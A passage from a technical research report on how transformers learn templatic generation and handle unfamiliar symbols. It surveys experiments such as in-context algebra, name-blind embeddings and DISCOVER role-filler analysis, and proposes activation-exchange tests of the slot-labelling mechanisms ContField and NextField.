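The top row shows that making copying easier isn't enough when all the symbols are new. When the standard transformer failed, it either left out the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. Checking whether the templatic transformers also replace capital pairs with lower-case ones would be an easy first step towards explaining their errors.

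With copy heads and normal embeddings, networks trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols all learned to handle one new symbol early in training, but only those trained on 9,600 kept the ability. Smolensky and colleagues' 676 lower-case pairs are close to the 600-symbol setting, and their transformers went through the training data dozens of times. These transformers may have handled capital pairs better early in training than at the end. Testing copies saved at earlier steps could show whether they did.

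### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

An obvious experiment would be to randomly reassign embeddings during training, which is close to what the resets do. If a transformer trained on templates this way could then handle new symbols, that would show that the architecture can learn a general template rule. But we still wouldn't know why the original transformers failed, because reassignment removes both possible causes by keeping the vectors distinct and preventing the network from building its rules around particular symbols.

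A better experiment would train only the vectors for the capital pairs, using ordinary templates, and freeze the original network's other weights so that its rules stayed the same. If accuracy rose to the level for lower-case pairs, the existing rules could evidently handle more symbols than the network was originally trained on. If accuracy stayed low however long the training lasted, the rules would have to change too.

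Even if the network succeeded, training might have turned each capital pair into a near-copy of some lower-case pair. To rule this out, researchers could assign each capital pair a random vector that the network has never trained on, drawn with the same average and spread as the lower-case pairs' vectors. If the network uses separate vectors for reading and writing, they would also have to estimate from the lower-case pairs how the two correspond. A general rule should work on these random vectors straight away.

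A simpler test, which needs no changes to the network, uses templates that drop a slot from the answer. If the dropped slot contains capital pairs and the others contain lower-case pairs, the network has to recognise the new symbols as slot contents but never has to write them. If it succeeds here but fails when the same symbols belong in the answer, that would mean the difficulty lies in copying. If it fails on both, that would mean the capital pairs already disrupt how it reads the template.

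### Training with symbols whose meaning changes

A network can't base its rules on a symbol's meaning if that meaning changes from prompt to prompt. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers under this condition. Their prompts consist of facts such as `ab=c` about the elements of a mathematical group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as addition on a clock face. The symbols for the elements came from a set of only 16 and were reassigned in every prompt, so `a` could stand for zero in one prompt and five in the next.

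The main network had four layers with eight attention heads each, and its training prompts contained 200 facts. It learned to answer nearly perfectly even when neither the fact in question nor its reversed form (`ba` for `ab`) appeared earlier in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues found several mechanisms by moving internal states between prompts. One attention head did most of the copying. When they took its output from a prompt that contained the required fact and inserted it into one that didn't, the probability of the correct answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copied from reversed facts, and it usually promoted whatever symbol it attended to, even when that symbol was wrong. ContField requires this kind of insensitivity to content.

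Other mechanisms did more than copy. Every group has a neutral element, which leaves the others unchanged, as zero does in addition. When a question involved this element, the network promoted both symbols in the question and then suppressed the one that earlier facts had shown to be neutral. For other questions, it tracked which symbols belonged to the same group and eliminated those that couldn't be the answer. For instance, if `ab=c`, then `ad` can't also be `c`. A small part of the network's internal state represented the set of possible symbols. When Todd and colleagues swapped only that part between two prompts, the answer changed as predicted 99.8 percent of the time.

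These rules transferred with almost perfect accuracy to groups of eight elements that were absent from training. Among structures that aren't groups, accuracy was high on semigroups, which keep the associative law, but at most 50 percent on quasigroups, which keep only the property that makes elimination possible. It was close to zero on magmas, which needn't obey any law. The low scores are partly unavoidable, since the facts in the prompt may not determine the missing one. On quasigroup problems that elimination could solve, accuracy reached 100 percent with about 50 facts in the prompt.

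Even within its training range, the network solved only about 60 percent of problems that required chaining several facts using the associative law.

The experiment shows that transformers can learn rules that work for any assignment of familiar symbols. It didn't include a seventeenth symbol, so it doesn't test whether those rules work for new symbols. In the templatic dataset, the role of each lower-case pair also changes from prompt to prompt, but the transformers trained on it failed on capital pairs. Changing what symbols mean between prompts therefore encourages transformers to learn general rules, but it doesn't ensure that new symbols have usable vectors.

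### Making the network ignore names

Another approach is to design the network to treat symbols alike whatever their names. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) proposes giving each interchangeable symbol an embedding with a learned part that all these symbols share and a random part that tells them apart. On copying and two kinds of logic problem, this method generalised to new symbols better than renaming symbols in the training data.

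Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, removed the dependence on random vectors. Their transformer processes one version of the prompt for each interchangeable symbol. In the version for a symbol F, F appears as "this symbol" and every other interchangeable symbol appears as "another symbol". The transformer processes all the versions with the same weights, passes information between them, and uses F's version to score F as the next token. Renaming the symbols in the input only changes the order of the versions, so, as Işık and Li proved, it renames the symbols in the answer in the same way and has no other effect. A new symbol adds another version but needs no vector of its own. The model did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at finding sequences of events that satisfy formulas in temporal logic.

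They also used a measure of consistency that would suit templates. Researchers rename the symbols of a prompt in several ways, collect the answers, undo the renaming and count how many different answers remain. If |P| is the number of renamed prompts and |U| the number of different answers, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|U| - 1}{|P| - 1}.$$

The measure is about 0.78 when ten renamed prompts produce three different answers, and 1 when the answers are completely consistent. A network can be consistently wrong, so the measure has to be reported with accuracy. Applying it to prompts with only lower-case pairs would show whether the templatic transformers' rules depend on which familiar symbols fill the slots.

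A name-blind transformer should handle capital pairs if its designers treat all letter pairs as interchangeable, but that wouldn't make it a good model of what ordinary transformers learn. If the special characters kept their individual embeddings, the design would also supply the distinction between slots and delimiters that PARSE has to determine.

### Do large language models do better?

Sceptics can argue that learned rules generally stay close to the training data. For example, the accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers fell to near zero once no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence. Large models are also sensitive to names. Işık and Li report that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2026) found that changes to a program that preserve its meaning, including renaming its variables, reduced language models' performance on coding tasks by up to 70 percent. Renaming may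 not account for the whole drop.

The main reply is that pretrained models handle unfamiliar slot contents far better than the small transformers did. GPT-4 got 54 of 100 prompts right with capital pairs. After five examples with lower-case pairs, it got 85 right when the cue had capital pairs and 95 when the cue also had lower-case pairs. A rule that worked only for the symbols in the examples would have failed completely on the capital pairs.

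Pretraining on text may also encourage general copying. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a pretrained GPT-2 learned one of their template tasks better than one with random initial weights. Some of the pretrained model's attention heads had strong diagonals in their weight matrices, much like the identity terms that the modified transformer adds.

Still, capital pairs are much less new to GPT-4 than they were to the small transformers. Smolensky and colleagues note that some of the random pairs may never have occurred in GPT-4's training text, but the letters or tokens that spell them certainly did, in many different contexts. GPT-4's score is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a pattern to an unusual combination of well-trained tokens, but little evidence that it can do so with tokens whose vectors are poorly trained.

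Google's Gemma 3 models allow a closer comparison because Google deliberately left 99 tokens in their vocabulary unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar these tokens' vectors were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.78 for unused tokens and 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 0.24 for unused tokens and 0.01 for ordinary ones, so the problem is smaller in the larger model but doesn't disappear.

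They then trained the 1-billion-parameter model further on logic problems. It reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or English adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were the unused tokens. The pretrained model was the same in each case, so the tenfold difference must come from the tokens, which supports the poor-vector explanation for this model. Filling template slots with these unused tokens, without further training, would match the capital-pair test much more closely than anything GPT-4 faced.

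## How the proposed mechanisms can be tested in trained models

Smolensky and colleagues examined only the outputs of the transformers they trained, but they proposed ways to check whether rules such as ContField and NextField operate inside such networks. Some checks test for one rule at a time in a head's attention or vectors, and others test for the labels that the rules would need. Researchers have since applied one of these methods to transformers on other tasks, and it worked well.

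### Matching attention patterns

The hand-built network predicts where each rule should attend. For instance, after the network writes J in Swap, ContField attends from that J to the K in the cue's question. Smolensky and colleagues suggest comparing these predictions with where each trained head puts most of its attention. They use a match to select heads for closer study, not as proof.

For most productions, a match would provide very little evidence. A head that always attends to its own position would match all 13 productions that read only the position they update, and one previous-token head would match the eight that read the position before. Only the ten productions that search by content predict distinctive attention patterns, and other mechanisms can produce even these. For example, an ordinary induction head also attends from J to K. So does a head that always attends three positions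 back, if every test prompt has Swap's layout.

Varying the slot lengths in prompts would rule out the fixed-distance explanation. Attention at the ends of slots would help to distinguish an ordinary induction head from ContField, because the induction head should attend from L to the final `A`, whereas ContField has no match there.

Attention doesn't show what a head copies, or whether the copied information affects the answer. A head that attends from J to K could be copying K's symbol or only its slot label. To find out, researchers have to change the head's output and see whether the answer changes. Comparing six heads with 31 rules also gives 186 chances of a coincidental match, so they need a baseline. Untrained copies of the network would show how good a match can arise by chance.

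### Fitting vectors with roles and fillers

Smolensky and colleagues also predict that, for each rule, some head in a trained model should have residual-stream, query, key and value vectors that correspond to those of the hand-built network, within some subspace and after a linear transformation. With four types of vector for each of 29 rules, this makes 116 predictions.

The suggested tool is DISCOVER, a method that goes back to McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. Researchers start with a guess about what a vector contains, expressed as roles and fillers. For K in Swap, the guess might be "symbol: K, field: y, region: cue's question". DISCOVER then learns a vector for each role and each filler, along with a matrix W and a bias b, so that

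$$\hat h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

is as close as possible to the network's actual vector h. Here "vec" means writing the grid of numbers as a single list. The final step puts $\hat h$ in place of h and lets the rest of the network continue. The share of correct answers is called the substitution accuracy.

The method can distinguish between guesses about which roles a network uses. In one of the 2018 experiments, a recurrent network read up to six digits into a single vector and then reproduced them. Substitution accuracy was above 0.99 when the roles gave each digit's position from both ends, 0.87 when they gave it only from the left, and 0.11 when they gave it only from the right. Only roles that gave positions in a tree fit a network built around tree structures.

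For templates, the competing guesses would be abstract field labels, slot numbers and neighbouring delimiters. The Swap template alone can't distinguish between them, so the test needs many templates, with V sometimes before the first slot and sometimes before the third.

Smolensky and colleagues recommend a version of DISCOVER that works in reverse, from the network's vector to the symbols. It looks for a subspace that fits the guess and ignores the rest of the vector. This suits trained transformers, whose vectors probably contain much more than template labels.

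### The SCAN demonstration

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROLE for cases where researchers have no good guess about the roles. ROLE is a second network that learns to assign roles by itself. It was tested on SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice after run left" into a list of actions.

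The network studied was a GRU, a recurrent network that compresses the whole command into one vector of 100 numbers. It got 98.47 percent of new commands right. ROLE could assign each word any of 50 roles, which had no meaning at the start. ROLE's approximations gave the correct actions 94.83 percent of the time, while no human-designed role scheme exceeded 44 percent.

Soulos and colleagues then edited the vector directly. To turn "twice" into "thrice", they subtracted the contribution of "twice" in its role and added that of "thrice" in the same role:

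$$h' = h - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{twice}} \otimes r) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{thrice}} \otimes r).$$

The network's output changed to the actions for "jump thrice after run left", with one more jump at the end. The edits remained highly accurate even when Soulos and colleagues made several in a row. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the network used the edited part as the analysis predicted and the rest of its output stayed the same.

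But the network wasn't a transformer. Soulos and colleagues excluded transformers because ROLE needs a single vector for the whole input, and a transformer has one for every token at every layer.

### DISCOVER on transformers

Several of the same researchers extended DISCOVER to transformers in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). They began with small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters: standard transformers, transformers that had to compress the list into one vector, GRUs, and networks with only fully connected layers. Roles based on a letter's position from both ends of the list fitted all of them well, with an average substitution accuracy of at least 0.973 for every combination of network and task.

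The more ambitious experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. At every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for all of the input except text that was the same in every prompt. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points on average. The best role scheme assumed that each token's vector describes that token and all earlier ones.

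They also made 31 kinds of edit to the model's vectors, and the answer changed as predicted 90 percent of the time on average. Some edits changed a word or number. Others moved material to a new place without changing it, which is closer to what a template requires. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject succeeded 98 percent of the time, and moving a whole prepositional phrase, such as "near the gardener", succeeded 89 percent of the time.

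Of these results, the phrase edits come closest to moving the contents of a slot. However, each word in the phrase had its own role, so the edits don't show that all the words share one label, as the symbols of a slot do in PARSE. McCoy and colleagues didn't test templatic generation, though one of their tasks, turning active sentences into passive ones, resembles it. The prompts for that task included worked examples but also asked for the passive in plain English, so the model didn't have to infer the pattern.

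When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors of the word they wanted to replace or move, replacing it still worked nearly as well as before, but moving it worked much less well. The model had apparently recorded the sentence's structure at other tokens too. In Swap, changing the slot label at J might therefore fail simply because K, L or the final `A` still holds the old information.

### Fits that prove too little

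The simplest prediction about labels is that all the symbols of a slot have the same projection on some subspace of the residual stream. A useful test must also require that different slots have different projections and that one subspace works for many prompts. Without these requirements, the prediction is trivially true, because the 20 vectors of the Swap prompt span at most 20 of the 512 dimensions and so all have zero projection on the orthogonal complement, which has at least 492 dimensions.

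Position could still make the test appear to succeed, since neighbouring symbols may have similar vectors. Swap offers a simple way to check this, because J and L are two places apart in the same slot, while G and J are two places apart in different slots. If the subspace holds slot labels, J should match L but not G.

Linear maps can also fit meaningless labels. If each vector has 512 numbers, a linear map can fit any labels for up to 512 linearly independent vectors. Researchers therefore have to fit the map on one set of prompts and test it on another. Repeating the procedure with random slot labels would show how much of the fit is spurious.

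A more flexible map can mislead even on new prompts, because it can do the parsing itself. An untrained transformer's vectors already contain information about the symbols and their positions. A large enough network, used as the map, could learn to infer the slots from that information, making it seem that the transformer represents them. As checks, the same analysis should fail on an untrained transformer and succeed on the hand-built network, whose labels are known. The second check would be more realistic if the labels were spread over all the neurons, a code that Smolensky and colleagues showed would work equally well.

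McCoy and colleagues used several such controls. One role scheme ignored order by giving every item the same role, and it fitted their list-processing networks poorly. Another defined an item's role by its two neighbours. It fitted worse than a scheme that counted an item's place from both ends, despite having 729 roles rather than 21, so extra parameters alone didn't explain the good fits.

Their most demanding control withheld some combinations of role and filler while DISCOVER was learning. For example, it might never see C in third place. If the network stored "C in third place" as an indivisible unit, DISCOVER would have no way to predict its vector. At best it could put the leftover letters into the leftover places at random, and with n withheld combinations it would be right with probability

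$$\frac{1}{n!}.$$

For three combinations, that is one in six. DISCOVER did clearly better than this for nearly all the networks, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. A template version would keep a particular letter pair out of slot y while DISCOVER learns, then test prompts where slot y contains that pair.

Even a sound fit can credit a network with information it doesn't use. Roles that count from both ends can perfectly describe a network that counts only from the left, because they include everything it uses. Similarly, a scheme that combines field labels with slot numbers would fit a network that has only slot numbers. Researchers can check for this by simplifying the scheme until it no longer fits.

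DISCOVER's substitute vectors can also work better than the originals. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network got 71 percent of complex sentences exactly right from the original vectors and 96 percent from the substitutes. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's own structure is only approximately symbolic and that DISCOVER supplies a cleaner version. That is plausible, but it means high substitution accuracy can make a network look more orderly than it is.

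Substitution accuracy is also a poor measure of what the fit leaves out. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the vectors that three large language models produce for simple sentences. They report that the fits explained more than 60 percent of the variance in each model, which leaves up to 40 percent unexplained. They also show mathematically that several common methods, including linear probes and swapping activations, should work on any network with role-filler structure. If so, success with several of these methods on the same network is weaker evidence than the same number of independent confirmations would be.

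### Accounts that hold only at familiar sizes

The parts of a mechanism that an explanation leaves out matter most outside the training range. Suppose a transformer finds each slot both by its number and by the delimiter before it, and either is enough when a prompt has up to four slots. A researcher who removes the delimiter information sees no loss of accuracy on these familiar prompts and concludes that the network uses slot numbers. With seven slots, the numbers may become unreliable, and the network may rely on the delimiter information to answer correctly. The researcher's account would then be wrong about how the network generalises, even though it was accurate on every familiar prompt.

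Researchers can test a proposed account by developing it on familiar template sizes and then comparing it, unchanged, with the network on larger templates. The account should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The hand-built network would fail this test as a model of the attention-only transformer, because it solves every seven-slot prompt and the transformer solves a third of them.

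Simply counting how often the account and the network are both right or both wrong would be too lenient. If each solved 33.46 percent of prompts independently, they would agree on

$$0.3346^2 + 0.6654^2 \approx 0.55$$

of them by chance. Comparing the actual wrong answers is much more demanding, since a wrong seven-slot answer can take thousands of forms.

### Exchanging the order of the answer

The six-layer, attention-only transformer suits an experiment on ordering because it scored best on both structural tests and has only one head per layer. The experiment needs two prompts that differ only in the order of the example's answer. The full stops in these prompts follow the dataset.

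| Prompt | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | `Q B C V D E A D E V B C .` | `J K L V F G .` |
| Unreversed | `Q B C V D E A B C V D E .` | `F G V J K L .` |

Both prompts end with the same cue, `Q F G V J K L A`, at the same positions, so any difference between the network's vectors at the final `A` must come from the order of the example's answer.

Researchers would run the network on the reversed prompt and, after one layer, replace only the vector at the final `A` with the corresponding vector from the unreversed prompt. They would then let the network write a complete answer, and repeat the test for each of the six layers. After an early layer, the vector may not yet contain the order, so replacing it should have no effect. After some later layer, replacing it should change the first symbol of the answer from J to F.

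That change alone wouldn't show whether the vector contained "slot x comes next" or the symbol F itself. Giving the unreversed prompt a different cue, such as `Q M N V P R S A`, would distinguish the two. If the network then writes F, the exchanged vector referred to the first slot, and if it writes M, the vector already contained the symbol. NextField predicts F when the vector is exchanged after an earlier layer and M after a later one, because the proposed mechanism selects a slot before it looks up the contents.

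The rest of the answer can distinguish between the three explanations of ordering, because the exchange directly alters only the first choice and the explanations differ in what the network does next. For the seven-slot test, suppose the original example gives the slots in the order 3, 6, 1, 7, 2, 5, 4, and the other prompt exchanges the first two, so its order begins 6, 3. Each slot in the example holds one symbol, so the exchange doesn't shift anything else.

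| Explanation | Answer with two slots | Order with seven slots |
|---|---|---|
| Slot labels and NextField | `F G .` | 6, 1, 7, 2, 5, 4 |
| Ordinal numbers | `F G V F G .` | 6, 6, 1, 7, 2, 5, 4, if the numbers extend past four |
| Recall of a whole template | `F G V J K L .` | No stored order to exchange |

If the network uses NextField, it continues from slot x, which comes last in the original example, so it stops. In the seven-slot version, it goes from slot 6 to slot 1 and leaves out slot 3. If the network counts, it next writes the second slot of the original answer. That is slot x, or slot 6 in the seven-slot version, so it writes the same contents twice. A network that recalls whole templates should follow the other prompt's order completely.

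The prediction for recall assumes that the network stores the order at the final `A` and reads it from there for the rest of the answer. If the network instead identifies the template again at every step, the exchange would affect only the first slot, and the result would look like counting. Testing orderings absent from training would then better distinguish recall from counting.

The seven-slot test works only when the network can solve both prompts without any exchange. At an accuracy of 33 percent, about 11 pairs in 100 would qualify if success on the two prompts were independent. The number would probably be lower for answers that use all seven slots. Networks that depend on recall, or on numbers that stop at four, should solve almost none of these prompts, so their errors on ordinary seven-slot prompts would be more informative.

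Two controls are essential. Replacing the vector with one from a prompt with different contents but the same order should not change the order of the answer. A random change of the same size should not make the network select slot x. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) similarly compared the internal effects of rules and evidence in a language model's prompt with those of a matched change that involved neither.

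### Linking a mechanism to generalisation

Finding NextField in a transformer wouldn't show that it causes the advantage on larger templates. The network might use it for familiar prompts and still fail with seven slots for some other reason. Three further tests would help show whether the mechanism affects the scores.

One test is to train the same network many times and check whether runs with a stronger mechanism generalise better. Researchers could measure strength by how reliably the exchange experiment changes the answer as NextField predicts. They should measure it on familiar sizes, because a network that fails on seven-slot prompts would almost automatically appear to have a weak mechanism there.

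Each published average comes from three runs, which is far too few to test whether a mechanism's strength correlates with accuracy. With three runs, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, but with 30 runs, 0.36 would be enough. A correlation could also arise because some runs are better overall, so it matters which kind of accuracy each mechanism's strength predicts. The strength of ContField should mainly predict accuracy on longer slots, and the strength of NextField should mainly predict accuracy on templates with more slots.

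Comparing checkpoints saved during training would also show whether accuracy on seven slots rises when NextField appears or only later. Wu and colleagues published a similar record for their variable-binding network on Variable Scope, an interactive site where readers can follow how the network changed during training and inspect the interventions.

Removing the mechanism is a more direct test, but this is difficult in the attention-only transformer. Each layer has one head, so disabling a head removes everything the layer does and would probably ruin the model's output on familiar prompts too. That would show only that the layer is necessary. Researchers would have to remove something narrower, such as the subspace that holds the label of the next slot.

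If the mechanism explains the transformer's advantage over Mamba, removing it should lower accuracy towards Mamba's scores on larger templates, which are zero with seven-symbol slots and 7 percent with seven slots. Accuracy on familiar sizes should stay near Mamba's 91 percent or above. Removing other subspaces of the same size should lower accuracy on the larger templates much less.

It is still unclear whether Mamba lacks the mechanism, but evidence from other recurrent networks suggests that it might not. The GRU trained on SCAN had role-filler structure, and so did the GRUs and fully connected networks that McCoy and colleagues studied. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that recurrent networks, like small transformers, learn to represent separate parts of the world in separate subspaces.

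If Mamba also labels slots, the labels alone can't explain why transformers do better. The two networks might differ in how reliably they use the labels to retrieve contents, or in whether the labels still work beyond four slots. Mamba has no attention patterns to compare with the rules, but researchers could fit its vectors and exchange its internal states in the same way. They would need to search as thoroughly as they did in the transformer, because otherwise failing to find labels would be only weak evidence that Mamba has none.

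Neural networks often generalise poorly to new combinations, even though McCoy and colleagues found that their representations are compositional. This may be because a network develops orderly representations only for the combinations it has seen in training. A transformer could then have clear labels for slots 1 to 4 and nothing comparable for slot 5. DISCOVER's success on withheld combinations doesn't rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues withheld them from DISCOVER but not from the networks under study.

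### Building the mechanism in

Researchers can also add a proposed feature to a network's design and test whether the network generalises better. For example, Lazić and colleagues added copy heads to help with new symbols. Such a test shows what the feature can do, but not whether ordinary transformers already have it. If anything, a large improvement suggests that they lack it or use it unreliably.

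Smolensky and colleagues suggest borrowing several features from the hand-built network. One is attention that selects a single position. They report that Csordás and colleagues constrained attention in a similar way in 2021 and substantially improved performance on algorithmic tasks when the test problems were more deeply nested than the training problems. Another feature is repeated layers, which the hand-built network uses to spread labels. Earlier work had explored this idea under the names Universal Transformer and Looped Transformer.

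*Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) builds much more structure into the network, which stores information as trees and keeps each item's place in the tree separate from its contents. At every step, a transformer chooses a mixture of three operations: taking the left branch of a tree, taking the right branch, and joining two trees. These operations work the same way whatever the trees contain.

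They compared this tree network with a standard transformer and with one that has repeated layers and relative positions, which encode the distance between tokens. The table gives the best accuracy from five runs. SCAN is the command task described earlier, and in GeoQuery a network turns English questions into database queries.

| Test | Standard transformer | Repeated layers | Tree network |
|---|---|---|---|
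| Active sentences and logical forms, new words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Active sentences and logical forms, new structures | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| SCAN, new words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| SCAN, very different word combinations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GeoQuery, withheld patterns | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The repeated layers brought only small gains, and the comparison can't show how much repetition contributed because the same models also used relative positions. The tree network did far better on several tests, including translation between sentences and logical forms, which is close to the example that opened this report. This is good evidence that operations on whole constituents can produce the kind of generalisation that templates require.

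But the tree network had help that a template-filling transformer doesn't get. In the task with logical forms, it received the input as a tree with the constituents already identified, so the task tested an equivalent of GEN without PARSE. On SCAN, its accuracy on longer sequences was 0.75 when a parser designed for the task supplied the output trees and 0.06 when every output tree had the same generic shape. Random noise that Soulos and colleagues added to the embeddings during training may also have contributed to the network's success with new words, since they found that this noise was important.

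The tree network scored below the standard transformer on GeoQuery, even on familiar kinds of question. The training sets contained only about 500 questions, in natural English. A built-in mechanism can improve generalisation where the task has the right structure, but it can also make learning harder where that structure is difficult to find.

For the templatic task, researchers could try a more modest construction, giving an ordinary transformer the correct field label for every symbol in the prompt as an additional input. They would draw the labels for each training prompt at random from a large set, so that the model would already have trained on the labels needed for a fifth, sixth or seventh slot. If accuracy on seven slots then rose to nearly 100 percent, the original network's main problem must have been finding and labelling slots. If accuracy stayed low, the difficulty would lie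 in using the labels to order the answer. Adding the same kind of labels to Mamba would show how much of the gap between the architectures remains once both can identify the slots.

### Reading a program from a trained network

The most complete test would be to recover a readable program from a trained transformer and compare it with PARSE and GEN. The compilers described earlier do the reverse, turning a program into weights.

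The SCAN study partly did this for a recurrent network, a GRU. Soulos and colleagues examined the roles ROLE assigned and wrote a set of rules that predicted all the roles in 98.7 percent of new commands. The rules make sense for the task. The GRU used one role only for the word "and" and another only in commands containing "after", and together these roles indicate the order of the actions. Other roles marked the last word of each part of the command, where "twice" or "thrice" would appear.

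These rules describe what the network's vector contains, but not how the weights produce that vector. McCoy and colleagues accept the same limit in their work on transformers, comparing it to describing the structure of a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. For templates, such a description could show that J, K and L share a label, but not whether the label spread from one symbol to the next, as in PARSE, or came directly from the nearest delimiter.

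Recovering the procedure a trained model uses requires evidence from its weights. Smolensky and colleagues predict that a trained network's query, key and value matrices contain blocks that carry a variable across unchanged except for a rotation or reflection. Song and colleagues' copying network had a similar block for matching symbols. A corresponding block for field labels would be strong evidence for NextField, especially if removing it stopped the network from ordering slots but not from copying them.

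Networks would be easier to interpret if each variable had its own part of the residual stream. Friedman and colleagues proposed such a "disentangled" stream in 2023, and Smolensky and colleagues suggest a softer version that uses a training penalty to encourage each variable to hold one definite value. A network trained in this way might yield a clear program, but that program could differ from the one an ordinary transformer learns. Researchers would still have to check whether it predicts the ordinary transformer's mistakes on larger templates.
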